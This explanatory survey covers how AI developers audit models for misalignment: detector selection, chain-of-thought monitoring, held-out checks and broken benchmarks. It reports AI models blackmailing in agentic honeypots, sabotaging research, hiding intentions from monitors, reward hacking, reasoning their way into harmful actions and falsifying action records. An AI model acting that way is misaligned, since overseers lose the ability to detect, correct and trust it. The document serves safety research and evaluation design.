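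Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that the documents a model is trained on before safety training can change what it learns from the safety training. They trained models on documents discussing a specification of good behaviour, then fine-tuned them on demonstrations. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if the earlier documents described different specifications. Both models might well get the same score on an audit made of cases like the demonstrations. To tell them apart, the auditor would need cases where following the two specifications would lead to different actions.

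The team tried many advice datasets and compared them partly by their honeypot results, so the 1% may make the winning dataset look slightly better than it is. This is a much weaker influence than training on the test, and the broader assessment supports the same ranking. However, Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations that assessment doesn't cover. They also don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to hack rewards if its training exercises encourage that.

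### Safe in conversation, unsafe with tools

The blackmail may have come from safety training that was too narrow. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. The safety training might have rewarded the behaviour by accident, or another part of training might have caused it as a side effect. Or the safety training might have left a gap, so that in an unfamiliar situation the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, partly from science fiction.

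Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary conversations, without the tools that an agent uses. This was enough while people mostly used the models for chat, but it didn't carry over to agents. Anthropic's researchers think this gap was largely responsible for the models' unsafe behavior as agents. An audit made of ordinary conversations would probably have had the same gap, since it would have tested the models in the format where their training worked.

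Several results support this explanation. Better safety data and the stories each reduced the misbehaviour without any change to the rest of training. Misalignment also continued to fall during reinforcement learning, whereas a faulty reward should have made it worse. In one honeypot about sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved less when the AI in the scenario was named Claude than when it had another name. It still misbehaved often as Claude, but the difference suggests that safety training had partly tied good behaviour to the Claude character.

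The team then changed the format of the safety exercises, keeping the users' harmful requests but adding tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts. The tools were no use for the requests, and every conversation still included a person. Even so, honeypot scores improved faster during training. Kutasov and colleagues call the resulting reduction in misbehaviour substantial in their introduction and a "small but significant improvement" in their results. The cautious reading is that varying the format helps somewhat, and that an audit should vary the format as well as the subject.

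### A published prompt that made models look worse

Publishing a test can also change how models respond to it. In *Published Safety Prompts May Create Evaluation Blind Spots*, Henselmans and Libert (2026) took an insider trading scenario from a well-known paper on deception by language models and compared the original prompt with other wordings of it. Qwen 3 and Llama 3 broke the rules significantly more often with the published prompt, and also with equivalent prompts of roughly the same length.

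In *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Public View*, Libert and Henselmans (2026) report that the older Llama 2's violations, by contrast, increased smoothly as the prompts got longer. They think the published prompt entered the training data of newer models and created a narrow weakness around that prompt.

The familiar prompt made two models look worse here, though one would expect a leaked test to make a model look better. This may be because articles about a safety test often describe a model failing it, and a model trained on them may continue the story in the same way. Kutasov and colleagues suspect something similar in their honeypots, where Claude seemed to treat the prompt as the opening of a drama about a dangerous AI. In either case, the result for the published prompt would be a poor guide to how the model handles the same situation when it is worded differently.

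The evidence is limited. The study used one scenario, and the effect was clear in only some of the models. The companies behind Qwen and Llama haven't released their training data, so Henselmans and Libert had to infer the prompt's role from the pattern of violations. Memorised wording can't be the full explanation, because other prompts of about the same length had a similar effect. Aithos Foundation, which ran the study, suggests testing many versions of each prompt and keeping some tests secret.

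### Choosing models with a detector or training against it

Secrecy keeps a test out of training data, but a developer can still weaken a secret test by acting on its results. How much this weakens the test depends on how the developer uses the results. Matt MacDermott, an AI safety researcher, has argued that using a detector to decide which models to keep is very different from training models until they pass it.

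In an example with invented numbers, a developer makes 1,000 training runs, of which 200 produce a misaligned model. A detector flags 90% of the misaligned models (180) and 5% of the others (40). If the developer discards every flagged model, 780 remain, of which 20 (2.6%) are misaligned.

Now suppose the developer keeps all 1,000 models and trains each flagged one until the detector no longer flags it. Training might make a misaligned model safe, or it might only stop the model from setting off the detector. If each outcome occurs in half of the 180 flagged misaligned models, 90 remain misaligned. Adding the 20 that the detector missed at the start gives 110 misaligned models, or 11% of the total.

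The result depends heavily on that half. If training really fixes a share f of the flagged misaligned models and does no harm to the others, the share of all models that remains misaligned is 0.20 − 0.18f.

| Flagged misaligned models that training really fixes | Misaligned models at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 3.8% |
| 97% | 2.5% |
| All | 2% |

Training therefore beats selection only if it fixes at least about 97% of the misaligned models that the detector flags. The detector can't show whether training has done this, because in every row of the table the detector flags nothing at the end, whether 2% or 20% of the models are misaligned.

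Selection works because a pass is evidence that a model is aligned. An aligned model passes 95% of the time and a misaligned one 10% of the time, so a pass multiplies the odds that a model is misaligned by 0.10/0.95, taking them from 1 to 4 to about 1 to 38. If the developer instead trains every flagged model until it passes, both kinds always pass, and a pass leaves the odds at 1 to 4.

One weakness of selection is that it needs good candidates. If 80% of the runs had produced misaligned models, the same detector would have passed 80 misaligned models and 190 aligned ones, so about 30% of the models that passed would have been misaligned. Selection is also expensive. Here the developer discards 22% of the runs, and 40 of the 220 discarded models are aligned. Few developers can afford to train their largest models many times.

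Repeated selection can also resemble training against the detector. Suppose a flawed recipe always produces a misaligned model, and each time the detector flags one, staff make an irrelevant change and train another. If each model has an independent 10% chance of escaping detection, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The staff may then believe that their last change solved the problem.

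What developers do between attempts matters more than the number of attempts. If the detector leads them to a training exercise that rewards cheating, and they correct it, they have removed a cause of the misalignment. Kutasov and colleagues describe a similar process, in which staff propose a cause, test it by experiment, and look for solutions that also improve results on a held-out test. Developers who just make changes until the detector stops flagging the model can do so without understanding the cause, and the misalignment may remain.

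### Penalties for the reasoning that a monitor flags

The clearest experimental evidence of the risk in training against a detector comes from research on chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning that many models write before they answer. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had GPT-4o read the reasoning of a more advanced model that was being trained on coding tasks. According to OpenAI, this monitor flagged reward hacking effectively. It gave the developers information about the model without affecting the reward.

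They also studied what happens when the training objective penalises the reasoning that the monitor flags. Under strong optimisation pressure, models could learn to hide their intentions and keep misbehaving. The penalty can still improve results for a while, which makes it tempting. The researchers recommended against strong, direct optimisation of the most advanced models' reasoning until someone finds a way to do it without teaching them to hide their intentions. The blogger thezvi quotes this advice in *The Most Forbidden Technique*.

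In terms of the earlier example, this is evidence that the share of flagged models that training really fixes can be well below 100%. It doesn't give a figure for other models or detectors. Later experiments have also produced conflicting results on when reinforcement learning makes reasoning harder to monitor.

The same ambiguity affects attempts to remove scheming, where a model pretends to share its developer's aims while pursuing others. OpenAI notes that when visible bad behaviour disappears after training, the model may have become honest or better at concealment. The company looked for the difference in the models' chains of thought, which it could do only because it had not put training pressure on them. A developer who had already trained the reasoning to look harmless would have lost this evidence.

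### Why imperfect penalties favour undetected violations

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses the incentives in a common kind of training, where an agent earns reward for completing a task and loses reward when an imperfect monitor detects that it has broken a safety rule. As in Gans and Holden's analysis of impossible tasks, training can favour breaking the rule if that earns more reward on average after penalties. Baum is concerned with what such training teaches an agent about rules in general.

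The monitor's own results can become misleading, as an example with invented numbers shows. A completed task earns 1 point, and each detected violation subtracts 1 point. An agent completes 60% of its tasks if it follows the rules and 90% if it breaks them. If the monitor detects a given kind of violation with probability p, an agent that commits it averages 0.9 − p points per task. When p is below 0.3, this is more than the 0.6 points the agent would average by following the rules.

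Suppose the monitor catches one kind of violation 80% of the time and another 10% of the time. The first earns 0.1 points and the second 0.8, so training discourages the first and encourages the second. If the agent initially commits each kind in 10% of its tasks, the monitor raises an alert in 9% of tasks. If training then eliminates the first kind and raises the second to 40% of tasks, alerts fall to 4% of tasks even though the number of violations has doubled.

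A larger penalty can reverse the incentive, but the size needed depends on the violations the monitor is worst at catching. To outweigh a gain of 0.3, the penalty F must be greater than 0.3/p, where p is the probability that the monitor catches the violation. F must therefore be more than 3 points for a violation the monitor catches 10% of the time, and more than 30 points for one it catches 1% of the time. The agent also receives this penalty for every false alarm, so a very large penalty may mostly train it to avoid anything that looks suspicious, including useful work.

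In Baum's account, an agent trained like this can come to treat safety rules as obstacles rather than as evidence of what the people who wrote them want. Such evidence would also guide it in cases the rules don't mention. With more training, the agent may get better at evading the monitor, and so become less safe. A better monitor helps, but according to Baum it leads to a contest in which a single loss might do too much harm if the agent is capable enough.

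Separate safety training may not solve this. An agent that can distinguish safety exercises from ordinary tasks may learn to follow the rules only in the exercises. It could then answer questions about the rules well and still break them during a task. The Claude 4 models had a similar gap between conversation and action, although Kutasov and colleagues attribute it to missing training data. That explanation is simpler, and the problem it describes is easier to fix.

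Baum also argues that the reward can distort an agent's reasoning even when the reasoning itself isn't graded. Suppose an agent is unsure whether an action is allowed. If it concludes that the action is fine, it completes the task and gets the reward. Otherwise, it stops and gets no reward. Training reinforces whatever led to the reward, including the conclusion that the action was fine. A monitor that reads the reasoning may then find a sincere-looking argument that the action was harmless.

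Recent incidents are consistent with this, though they don't prove it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) examines a security incident at the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026. As in the incidents Anthropic had disclosed, a Claude model wrongly stated that its targets were part of a simulation. The investigators suggest that training may have favoured models that reach a conclusion partly because acting on it helps them complete the task. They couldn't settle this, and recommended that people with detailed knowledge of the training investigate it.

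In one of the Anthropic incidents, the company's offline monitor, which checks records after the fact, would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour, because the model had justified its actions with invalid reasoning. The monitor needed a way to check the claim about the simulation against evidence from outside the model's account. Keeping the monitor out of training would not have solved this problem.

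It isn't known how often training produces the behaviour that Baum predicts. Even if a behaviour would earn the most reward, training can't reinforce it until the agent happens to try it. A model that starts with good habits may be less likely to do so. Kutasov and colleagues' safety improvements survived reinforcement learning, but the exercises in that experiment aimed at harmlessness. They didn't reward the model for tasks that it could complete more easily by breaking a rule, so the experiment doesn't test Baum's argument.

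### Training against some detectors and reserving others

A complete ban on training against detectors would be hard to defend. Developers already penalise harmful answers found by a classifier or an AI judge, and this makes models safer in many ordinary situations. Using detectors only to choose among candidate models doesn't help a developer whose candidates all fail. Fixing a misaligned model through training is a gain, even if some others only learn to pass the detectors.

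A developer could therefore train against some detectors and reserve others for the audit. Whether this works depends on how well the reserved detectors perform on models that have learned to pass the others. Suppose training against the first detector, A, has left 110 of the 1,000 models in the earlier example misaligned. The developer screens all 1,000 with a reserved detector, B, and discards those it flags. Before the training, B had the same error rates as A, and the two made independent mistakes.

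B should still catch 90% of the 20 misaligned models that A never flagged, because A's verdicts never changed them. The other 90 models learned to pass A, which may have made them harder for B to detect too.

| Share of those 90 models that B detects | Misaligned models after screening with B |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.3% |
| 78% | 2.5% |
| 45% | 5.7% |
| None | 9.8% |

If the developer had never trained against A and had only screened the original models with B, 2.6% of the models that passed would have been misaligned. Training against A therefore lowers that share only if B can still detect at least about 78% of the models that learned to pass A.

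Screening the original models with both detectors and training against neither would work even better, leaving about 0.3% misaligned, but it would discard 28% of the runs. The 0.3% figure depends on the detectors making mistakes independently, which AI judges rarely do. Two detectors that read a model's reasoning are especially likely to fail together, because a change that makes the reasoning look harmless affects both.

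One proposed experiment would measure the number in the table's left column. Researchers would start with model organisms, which are models they have deliberately given a known flaw, and measure how well several methods detect it, such as reading the chain of thought, applying probes to internal activity and testing behaviour. They would then train against one method and measure how much worse the others become at detecting the flaw. Repeating this with each method would show which ones a developer can use in training without weakening the others much. The flaw must be known because researchers otherwise couldn't tell whether training had removed it or only taught the model to pass the checks.

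Researchers have run parts of this experiment, though apparently not the full comparison. Kutasov and colleagues trained on imitations of one test and found that results on separate audits did not improve, but they didn't measure whether those audits had become worse at detecting the remaining flaws.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, approached the problem from the other end and asked whether damaged reasoning can recover. They worked with three model organisms whose chains of thought had become less useful to a monitor. One had learned to compress its reasoning, another had trained against a monitor, and the third had learned from synthetic documents. They then added a stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. The measure is mutual information,

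I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C),

where C is the chain of thought, Y is the output and H is uncertainty. The reward is high when reading the reasoning makes the output much easier to predict.

All three models became easier to monitor. The same training also helped monitors and probes predict unsafe responses in models whose reasoning had not been damaged. The method uses no monitor and no labels for good or bad reasoning, so it does not directly reward a model for satisfying a particular detector. But it still optimises the chain of thought, and reasoning can predict an action well while giving a false justification for it, as when an agent wrongly argues that its target is a simulation and then attacks it.

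A reserved detector can also lose accuracy when nobody trains against it. Wang, Low, Che and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied two warning signs in OpenAI's models. One is how well a model can solve problems without writing any reasoning, since a monitor can't read steps it doesn't write down. The other is how much a model can control what its written reasoning looks like. Better pretraining and some architecture changes strengthened the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could strengthen the second. They call both measures imperfect, but expect reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more capable. A detection rate measured on an older model may therefore overstate how well the detector works on a newer one.

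OpenAI's published policy in October 2026 was to rely on several kinds of monitor and to limit the pressure on one of them. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 29 October 2026) describes a layered system for the company's internal use of models. The first layer is probes of the models' internal activity, followed by a model that reviews what the agents do, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. People respond to what the system finds. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has testers try to defeat the system. It also discusses how to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to evade the monitors.

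OpenAI tries to avoid applying strong optimisation pressure directly to chains of thought, and to keep measuring how easy they are to monitor. This still allows weaker or indirect pressure. For example, staff may fix a faulty reward after a monitor reveals it, which is usually a good use of the information. But if they judge each fix by whether the same monitor stops flagging misbehaviour, they are again selecting for models that pass it. They then need a detector that played no part in the fixes to tell whether the misbehaviour has stopped.

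## How to build checks that do not depend on the reward

A detector that nobody has trained against can still share the reward's blind spots. Developers can find and reduce this overlap in five steps. Each step misses some failures, and all five together miss a few.

### Step one: make a table of qualities

The developer starts with a coverage table that has one row for each quality people care about. The rows should come from users' complaints and past incidents as well as the specification, since a table based on the specification alone would repeat its omissions. For each quality, the developer writes down how the reward measures it and how the audit measures it, including the judge and the data. For the invented tutoring model, part of the table might look like this:

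| Quality | Source of the row | Reward | Audit | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct algebra | Guidelines | AI judge, template exercises | Same judge, same template with new numbers | Judge and cases |
| Enjoyable sessions | Guidelines | Pupils' ratings | Pupils' ratings | Signal |
| Clear explanations | Guidelines | AI judge, template exercises | Teachers, template exercises | Cases |
| Privacy | Past incident | Filter program | Same filter program | Everything |
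| Noticing a wrong first step | Past incident | None | Teachers, real pupils' questions | None |
| Leaving the work to the pupil | Parents' complaints | None | None | Gap |
| Honesty about exam chances | Parents' complaints | None | None | Gap |

The audit covers five of the seven qualities, but for three of those it mostly repeats what the reward already measures. Only the teachers' marks add much new information. The two gaps are urgent because both missing qualities conflict with the reward. Pupils may give higher ratings to a tutor that does their work or spares them bad news. A gap unrelated to the rewarded qualities would be less urgent.

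In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) drew up a similar table of which of seven conditions could make each of seven AI safety techniques fail. The conditions include systems becoming deceptive early in training and work being hardly easier to judge than to do. They compared the techniques because safeguards that always fail together are no better than one, which also applies to panels of judges.

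In their table, reinforcement learning from human feedback is vulnerable to five of the seven conditions. Replacing the human judgements with an AI's leaves all five in place and adds a sixth, collusion between AI systems. A more promising pair is debate, where two AIs argue in front of a judge, and representation engineering, which alters a model's internal activity. They share only one vulnerability in the table, which is that good behaviour learned in training may not carry over to new situations. An auditor can compare checks in the same way. A new check is most useful if it works under the conditions where the existing ones fail, even if it is mediocre under the others.

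Dung and Mai compared training techniques, not audits, and they call their analysis highly exploratory. Their table and text are also inconsistent in places, for example on iterated amplification, in which a person splits a task into parts for weaker AIs to solve. In the table, deception and collusion don't threaten this technique, but according to the text it may be prone to both. A developer can avoid such confusion by recording the evidence for each entry.

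Finding the missing rows is harder than filling in the known ones. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) uses a grid from risk management to sort 210 safety benchmarks by whether people are aware of a risk and whether they understand it. It puts 170 under risks that people know about and understand, such as toxic language. Another 33 look for new forms of an anticipated risk, such as new ways to get around a model's safeguards. Only 5 cover risks that specialists understand but safety testers usually overlook, and only 2 search for risks nobody has foreseen. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and regard the exact counts as indicative.

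Each part of the grid suggests a different way to find rows. For anticipated risks, the tutor's developer could pay people to trick the tutor into doing their homework. For overlooked ones, it could ask teachers, who have long known that pupils can follow a worked solution and still be unable to produce one. Unforeseen risks require open-ended exploration, and the table can only record what that exploration finds. Yu and colleagues also recommend stating which risks a benchmark leaves out. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks did this.

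A coverage table can't reveal a quality that nobody has thought of. It also records what the designers meant a check to measure, which may differ from what it does measure.

### Step two: test whether the measures are distinct

Ten safety scores may contain much less than ten scores' worth of information. To find out how much, a developer can score many models (or many answers) on every measure and calculate the correlation between each pair of measures. The eigenvalues λ of the resulting correlation matrix show how much of the variation lies along each independent direction. The effective dimension is

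d = (Σλ)² / Σλ².

It is 1 when all the measures rise and fall together, and equals the number of measures when none of them are correlated.

Suppose there are ten measures and every pair has a correlation of 0.8. One eigenvalue is 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2, and the other nine are 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. They add up to 10, so

d = 10² / (8.2² + 9 × 0.2²) = 100 / 67.6 ≈ 1.5.

The ten measures therefore act like about one and a half. Since Σλ² equals the sum of the squared entries in the matrix, k measures that all have the same correlation r with each other have an effective dimension of k/(1 + (k − 1)r²). At a correlation of 0.8, adding more measures could never raise this above 1/0.64, or about 1.6. The earlier formula for the effective number of judges uses r rather than r² because it describes how much noise remains in the judges' average.

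The tests in real suites overlap a lot. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) found that the six scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, had an effective dimension of 1.7 across 4,576 models. Two of the six scores had a correlation of 0.96.

The result depends heavily on which models the developer includes. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (Wang, 2026) reports an effective dimension of 2.1 for 12 benchmarks across 295 models, but 4.8 for the better half of those models. Large models beat small ones at almost everything, which makes different tests look alike. A correlation can even change sign. In Sha and Zhao's data, a mathematics test and a reasoning test correlated at about 0.5 across all the models and at −0.64 within a selected group of 188. A developer who wants to know whether two measures will diverge during training should therefore compare successive versions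 of its own model, or at least models of similar ability.

The same calculation works for the parts of a reward. ArmoRM, an open reward model, gives each answer 19 scores with names such as helpfulness, honesty and safety, and combines them. In an informal analysis of 1,600 answers, 25 of the 171 pairs of scores had correlations above 0.7, including helpfulness with correctness (0.94) and safety with honesty (0.86). The 19 scores formed about five groups. The average absolute correlation was 0.454, so the effective dimension is at most 19/(1 + 18 × 0.454²), or about 4.

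The scores' names also did not reliably describe what they measured. On about 200 pairs of answers that differed mainly in helpfulness, ArmoRM's helpfulness score favoured the more helpful answer 67% of the time and its safety score did so 71% of the time. The difference between the two rates could be due to chance, but a score that measured only safety should have favoured the more helpful answer close to half the time. To test any measure this way, an auditor can build pairs of answers that differ in one quality and are as similar as possible in the others.

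### Safety scores that measure general ability

A safety measure may also differ from other safety measures but still track general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested for this across dozens of models. They summarised each chat model's results on 12 ability benchmarks as one number, using the direction along which the models differed most. This direction accounted for 71% of the variation. They then calculated each safety benchmark's correlation with that number.

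Scores on ETHICS, which tests knowledge of moral norms, had an 82% correlation with model capability, and scores on TruthfulQA, which tests for misconceptions, had an 81% correlation. A developer could raise such scores by training a larger model and present the gain as progress on safety, the practice the paper's title refers to. The correlation for sycophancy was −67%, meaning that more capable chat models flattered users more. A measure's formula could matter as much as its subject. Two common measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy had very different correlations with accuracy, 95.5% and 20%. Ren and colleagues caution that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

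*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses 53 models and 56 benchmarks to examine whether tests of the same concept rank models more similarly than tests of different concepts. For safety, they often don't. Rankings from two tests of bias, or two tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, may be almost uncorrelated. This could mean that one of the tests is poor, or that the concept has several parts.

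BBQ, often the only bias test in recent reports on commercial models, shows that a test can measure something other than what its name suggests. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. The correlation of BBQ accuracy with reasoning tests was 0.15 higher than its correlation with other bias tests.

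Desai and colleagues also found that a shared scoring method can matter more than a shared concept. They compared how well each explained why tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal produced similar rankings. Whether both tests used an AI judge, or neither did, strongly predicted similarity. Once they allowed for this, a shared concept predicted no extra similarity. When they sorted the tests into three scoring formats instead of two, a shared concept did have an effect, about half as large as that of a shared format. They didn't adjust for general ability, which may account for some of the pattern. Even so, the findings are a reason to be suspicious of a coverage table in which one AI judge supplies every result in a column.

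A handful of models is too few to establish whether two safety tests are correlated. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared two safety tests for AI agents and at first found an apparent trade-off, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

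Ten random number generators would have an effective dimension close to ten in step two, so the developer also needs to check that each measure gives similar results when repeated. A measure that is highly correlated with another may still be needed. Desai and colleagues found that models which refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so good scores on one test tend to accompany bad scores on the other. The formula squares correlations and therefore treats this negative correlation as repetition, but a developer who dropped one of the two tests could ruin the quality it measures by pursuing the other. Further training may also change the correlations, which describe only the models the developer has already tested.

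### Step three: add evidence from another source

Different measures can still share an error, so the next step is to add anchors from outside the panel of judges. Four kinds are common, and each suits different rows of the table.

An exact verifier is a program that can prove an answer right or wrong. For the tutor, it could substitute the solution back into the equation. An answer's length or confidence doesn't affect the result, but the verifier can only check what someone can state exactly, which excludes most of the qualities that training tends to damage.

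Experts can judge candour or clarity if they have enough time and can see the relevant facts, but their labels are expensive, so samples are often too small. In a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues compared an AI judge with an expert on 30 items, and the two agreed on 77%. With so few items, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 88%. The disagreements arose mainly when the expert saw a meaning beyond the literal words, and in those cases a teenager in trouble would most need the judge to be right.

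Outcomes such as the tutored pupils' exam results are the most direct evidence of whether a product works, but they arrive late. They also have many causes, so the developer would need to compare them with the results of similar pupils who used the old tutor.

Full records of an agent's actions can show that it reached a correct result in a forbidden way, as in the ExploitGym evaluation. Some agents in that evaluation falsified their records, so software that the agent can't alter should write the records.

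### Checking whether an anchor shares the judges' errors

The earlier two-anchor correction assumes that the anchors' errors are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors. Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, shows how to estimate the relationship using at least two judges and two anchors.

Let T be the variance of true quality and C the variance of the error that all the judges share. Each anchor's scores may also move with that shared error, and b₁ and b₂ are the covariances that describe how much. The auditor can't observe any of these directly, but can calculate four covariances from the scores:

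- K = T + C, between two judges
- M₁ = T + b₁, between the judges' average and the first anchor
- M₂ = T + b₂, between the judges' average and the second anchor
- P = T + b₁b₂/C, between the two anchors

Solving these equations gives

T = (KP − M₁M₂) / (K + P − M₁ − M₂),

and the other unknowns follow by subtraction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that K = 5, M₁ = 4.2, M₂ = 4.5 and P = 4.1. Then T = (20.5 − 18.9)/(9.1 − 8.7) = 4, so C = 1, b₁ = 0.2 and b₂ = 0.5. If each anchor's scores have a variance of 5, its errors have a variance of 1, and their correlations with the shared error are 0.2 and 0.5. Had the auditor assumed that both correlations were zero and used the earlier correction with a large panel, the estimated shared variance would have been 0.4 instead of 1.

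Trusting one anchor to test the other can be just as misleading. In Sunkavalli's simulations, the second anchor's true correlation was 0.5. An estimator that treated the first anchor as clean gave the correct value when that anchor was clean. When the first anchor's own correlation was 0.4, the estimate for the second fell to 0.27, and when the first anchor's correlation was 0.6, the estimate was about zero.

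Sunkavalli's formula makes the strong assumptions that the judges have one shared error that affects them all equally, respond equally to true quality, and have no other errors in common. A shared prompt template can break the last assumption, and an anchor will then usually look cleaner than it is. If a bias affects the judges and both anchors equally, the formula counts it as quality. The formula also breaks down when an anchor follows the shared error as closely as the judges do, because its denominator becomes zero. If all the scores are coarse ratings, such as 1 to 5, no number of anchors is enough to determine the correlations.

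No real panel has yet met these conditions. Sunkavalli's preliminary test checks whether all pairs of judges have similar covariances. Six AI judges from six companies failed it, and so did three people who had rated stories. When Sunkavalli applied the formula to the AI judges anyway, using artificial anchors with correlations of 0, 0.4 and 0.7, the estimates were 0.89, 0.96 and 1.03. The last estimate is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1.

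For now, the formula is more useful for choosing anchors than for measuring them. It supports the earlier advice to choose anchors that work in different ways, and it shows that adding judges can't make up for a poor anchor. To check that explanations are clear, the tutor's developer might combine teachers' marks with a test of whether pupils can solve the next problem alone. Teachers and AI judges may both overrate elegant prose, but elegance alone won't help pupils solve that problem. But an anchor doesn't help with a row it doesn't cover, and a quality such as candour may have only one good source of evidence.

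### Step four: hold some checks back

A check stays independent only if the developer keeps its cases and results out of training and routine tuning. American schools provide the best-measured precedent. In 1991 the education researcher Daniel Koretz and three colleagues described a school district that had switched to a new mathematics test for third-grade pupils. Average scores fell by about half a school year, then recovered over the next four years. The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of pupils, who scored about half a school year lower than on the new one. The pupils' overall mathematics had apparently changed little, because they had lost knowledge specific to the old test as they gained what they needed for the new one.

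Koretz and Sheila Barron later compared two tests in Kentucky. The state rewarded or penalised schools according to its own test, while a national test given to a sample of pupils had no consequences for schools. Between 1992 and 1996, mathematics gains on the state test were roughly four times as large as on the national one. Over a shorter period, fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test but hardly changed on the national one.

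A developer can make the same comparison by dividing the gain on a held-out check by the gain on the routine one. This ratio was about a quarter for mathematics in Kentucky, and close to zero for Claude Sonnet 4 after training on imitations of the honeypots.

For the tutor, another team could write the held-out cases from real pupils' questions, and teachers could judge the answers. The people who train the tutor would learn only whether it had passed. They would also log every use of the check, because even a secret check becomes less useful once staff use its results to choose among fixes.

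Holding tests back can matter even when nobody has trained on any of them. Wang randomly split the 12 benchmarks into six visible and six hidden ones 500 times, and ranked the better half of the models on each set. In 92% of the splits, the two sets had different models at the top, so the winner on one set of tests is a poor guide to the winner on another. This isn't evidence that anyone had tuned the models to particular tests, because many of them had very similar scores.

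Koretz could compare tests of the same school subject because educators broadly agree on what third-grade mathematics includes. There is no such agreement about safety, and tests with the same label often rank models differently. A small gain on the held-out check may therefore mean that the two checks measure different things, not that training inflated the routine score. One remedy is to run both checks on models that weren't trained to do well on either, and see how closely the results normally agree.

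Schools also change slowly, whereas a developer can run a check thousands of times in a week, and the check can lose its independence from the reward almost at once. In other ways, AI models are easier to study than pupils. Pupils may not try hard on a test that doesn't count, and researchers can't test the same child with and without a year of coaching. A developer can save a copy of the model before training, give the saved and trained versions the same questions in either order, and repeat the experiment.

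A large gain on both checks is only weak reassurance if the checks share a blind spot. If both Kentucky tests had ignored curiosity, neither could have shown whether pupils had become less curious. A ratio also can't show which quality suffered, or whether a model recognised both checks as tests.

### Step five: test the checks themselves

The first four steps assume that each measure works, but a measure may be broken. A quick way to check is to test a system that does nothing. *Rewarding Success as Risk* (Jiang, 2026) applied this test to VLA-Arena, a public safety leaderboard for models that control robots. The leaderboard reports how often each model completes its tasks and gives it a cost for unsafe events, such as knocking over an object. A lower cost is supposed to mean a safer model.

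Jiang kept the robot completely still, but an older version of the scoring software recorded a fallen teapot in 87% of the trials that included one. In another set of tasks, it recorded a fall in all 1,950 trials with stationary objects. A newer version recorded no falls in 5,720 trials.

The older software detected falls by comparing an object's position with a stored position that was wrong. In some tasks, it saved an object's orientation and then replaced the whole scene. In others, it saved a height about 7 cm above where the object came to rest. It also counted falls only when the robot completed its task, so false falls counted against a model only when it succeeded.

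Jiang then scored the same recorded runs with both versions, for two models called π₀ and SmolVLA:

| Model | Tasks completed | Average cost, older version | Average cost, newer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀ | 89% | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| SmolVLA | 36% | 3.9 | 15.3 |

The robots' actions were identical, but the two versions differed on which model was safer. Without the falls, the models differed by only 0.15 points on the older version, which is within the margin of error. In a further set of tasks, Jiang used the false penalty per success from the motionless robot to predict three models' penalties for falls. The actual penalties were 2% to 7% higher than predicted.

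Jiang doesn't accept the newer ranking as a measure of safety either. The newer version adds cost for every moment of contact with an obstacle and for falls when a task fails, so its costs partly reflect failure. The old problem also persists. Published results for 26 of the 30 leaderboard entries are consistent with the older software, and the standard installation package still contained it in November 2026. The developers had labelled the change a bug fix that wouldn't break anything.

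A do-nothing test for a language model can be a program that always gives the same answer. R-Judge asks models to decide whether records of AI agents' actions are unsafe, and 52.7% of its records are. Its main score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that calls everything unsafe finds all the unsafe records, and 52.7% of its warnings are correct, so its F1 is

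2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69.

Wang, Han and colleagues found that this beat five of 21 real models, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. If the score were instead the average of a model's accuracy on safe records and its accuracy on unsafe ones, the program would get 0.5, the same as guessing. The tutor's developer could test an empty reply, a refusal and a copy of the question. If any of these scores well for safety or clarity, that measure needs to be fixed.

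The opposite test is to plant a known fault and see whether the check finds it. The developer could edit 50 good tutoring sessions so that the tutor hands over the answer, mix them with unedited ones, and give them to the auditors unlabeled. If the auditors catch 45 of the 50 edited sessions, their detection rate for faults like these is probably between 79% and 96%. Planting faults of different sizes shows how sensitive a measure is. Pandey's rescaled measure of variety would have failed this test, since it barely changed after a large loss of categories.

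Finally, the developer can change something that shouldn't affect the score, such as the order of two answers, the pupil's name or the wording of an instruction, and check whether the score changes. The format of the answers probably caused a disagreement when Desai and colleagues compared their rankings of three models with those from HELM, an earlier collection of benchmarks. The two sets of rankings mostly agreed on ten benchmarks, with an average correlation of 0.74, but on four others the average was only 0.25. These four gave credit for a free-form answer only if it exactly matched a stored label, and HELM had shown the models worked examples while Desai and colleagues had not. Desai and colleagues left these four out of their main analysis.

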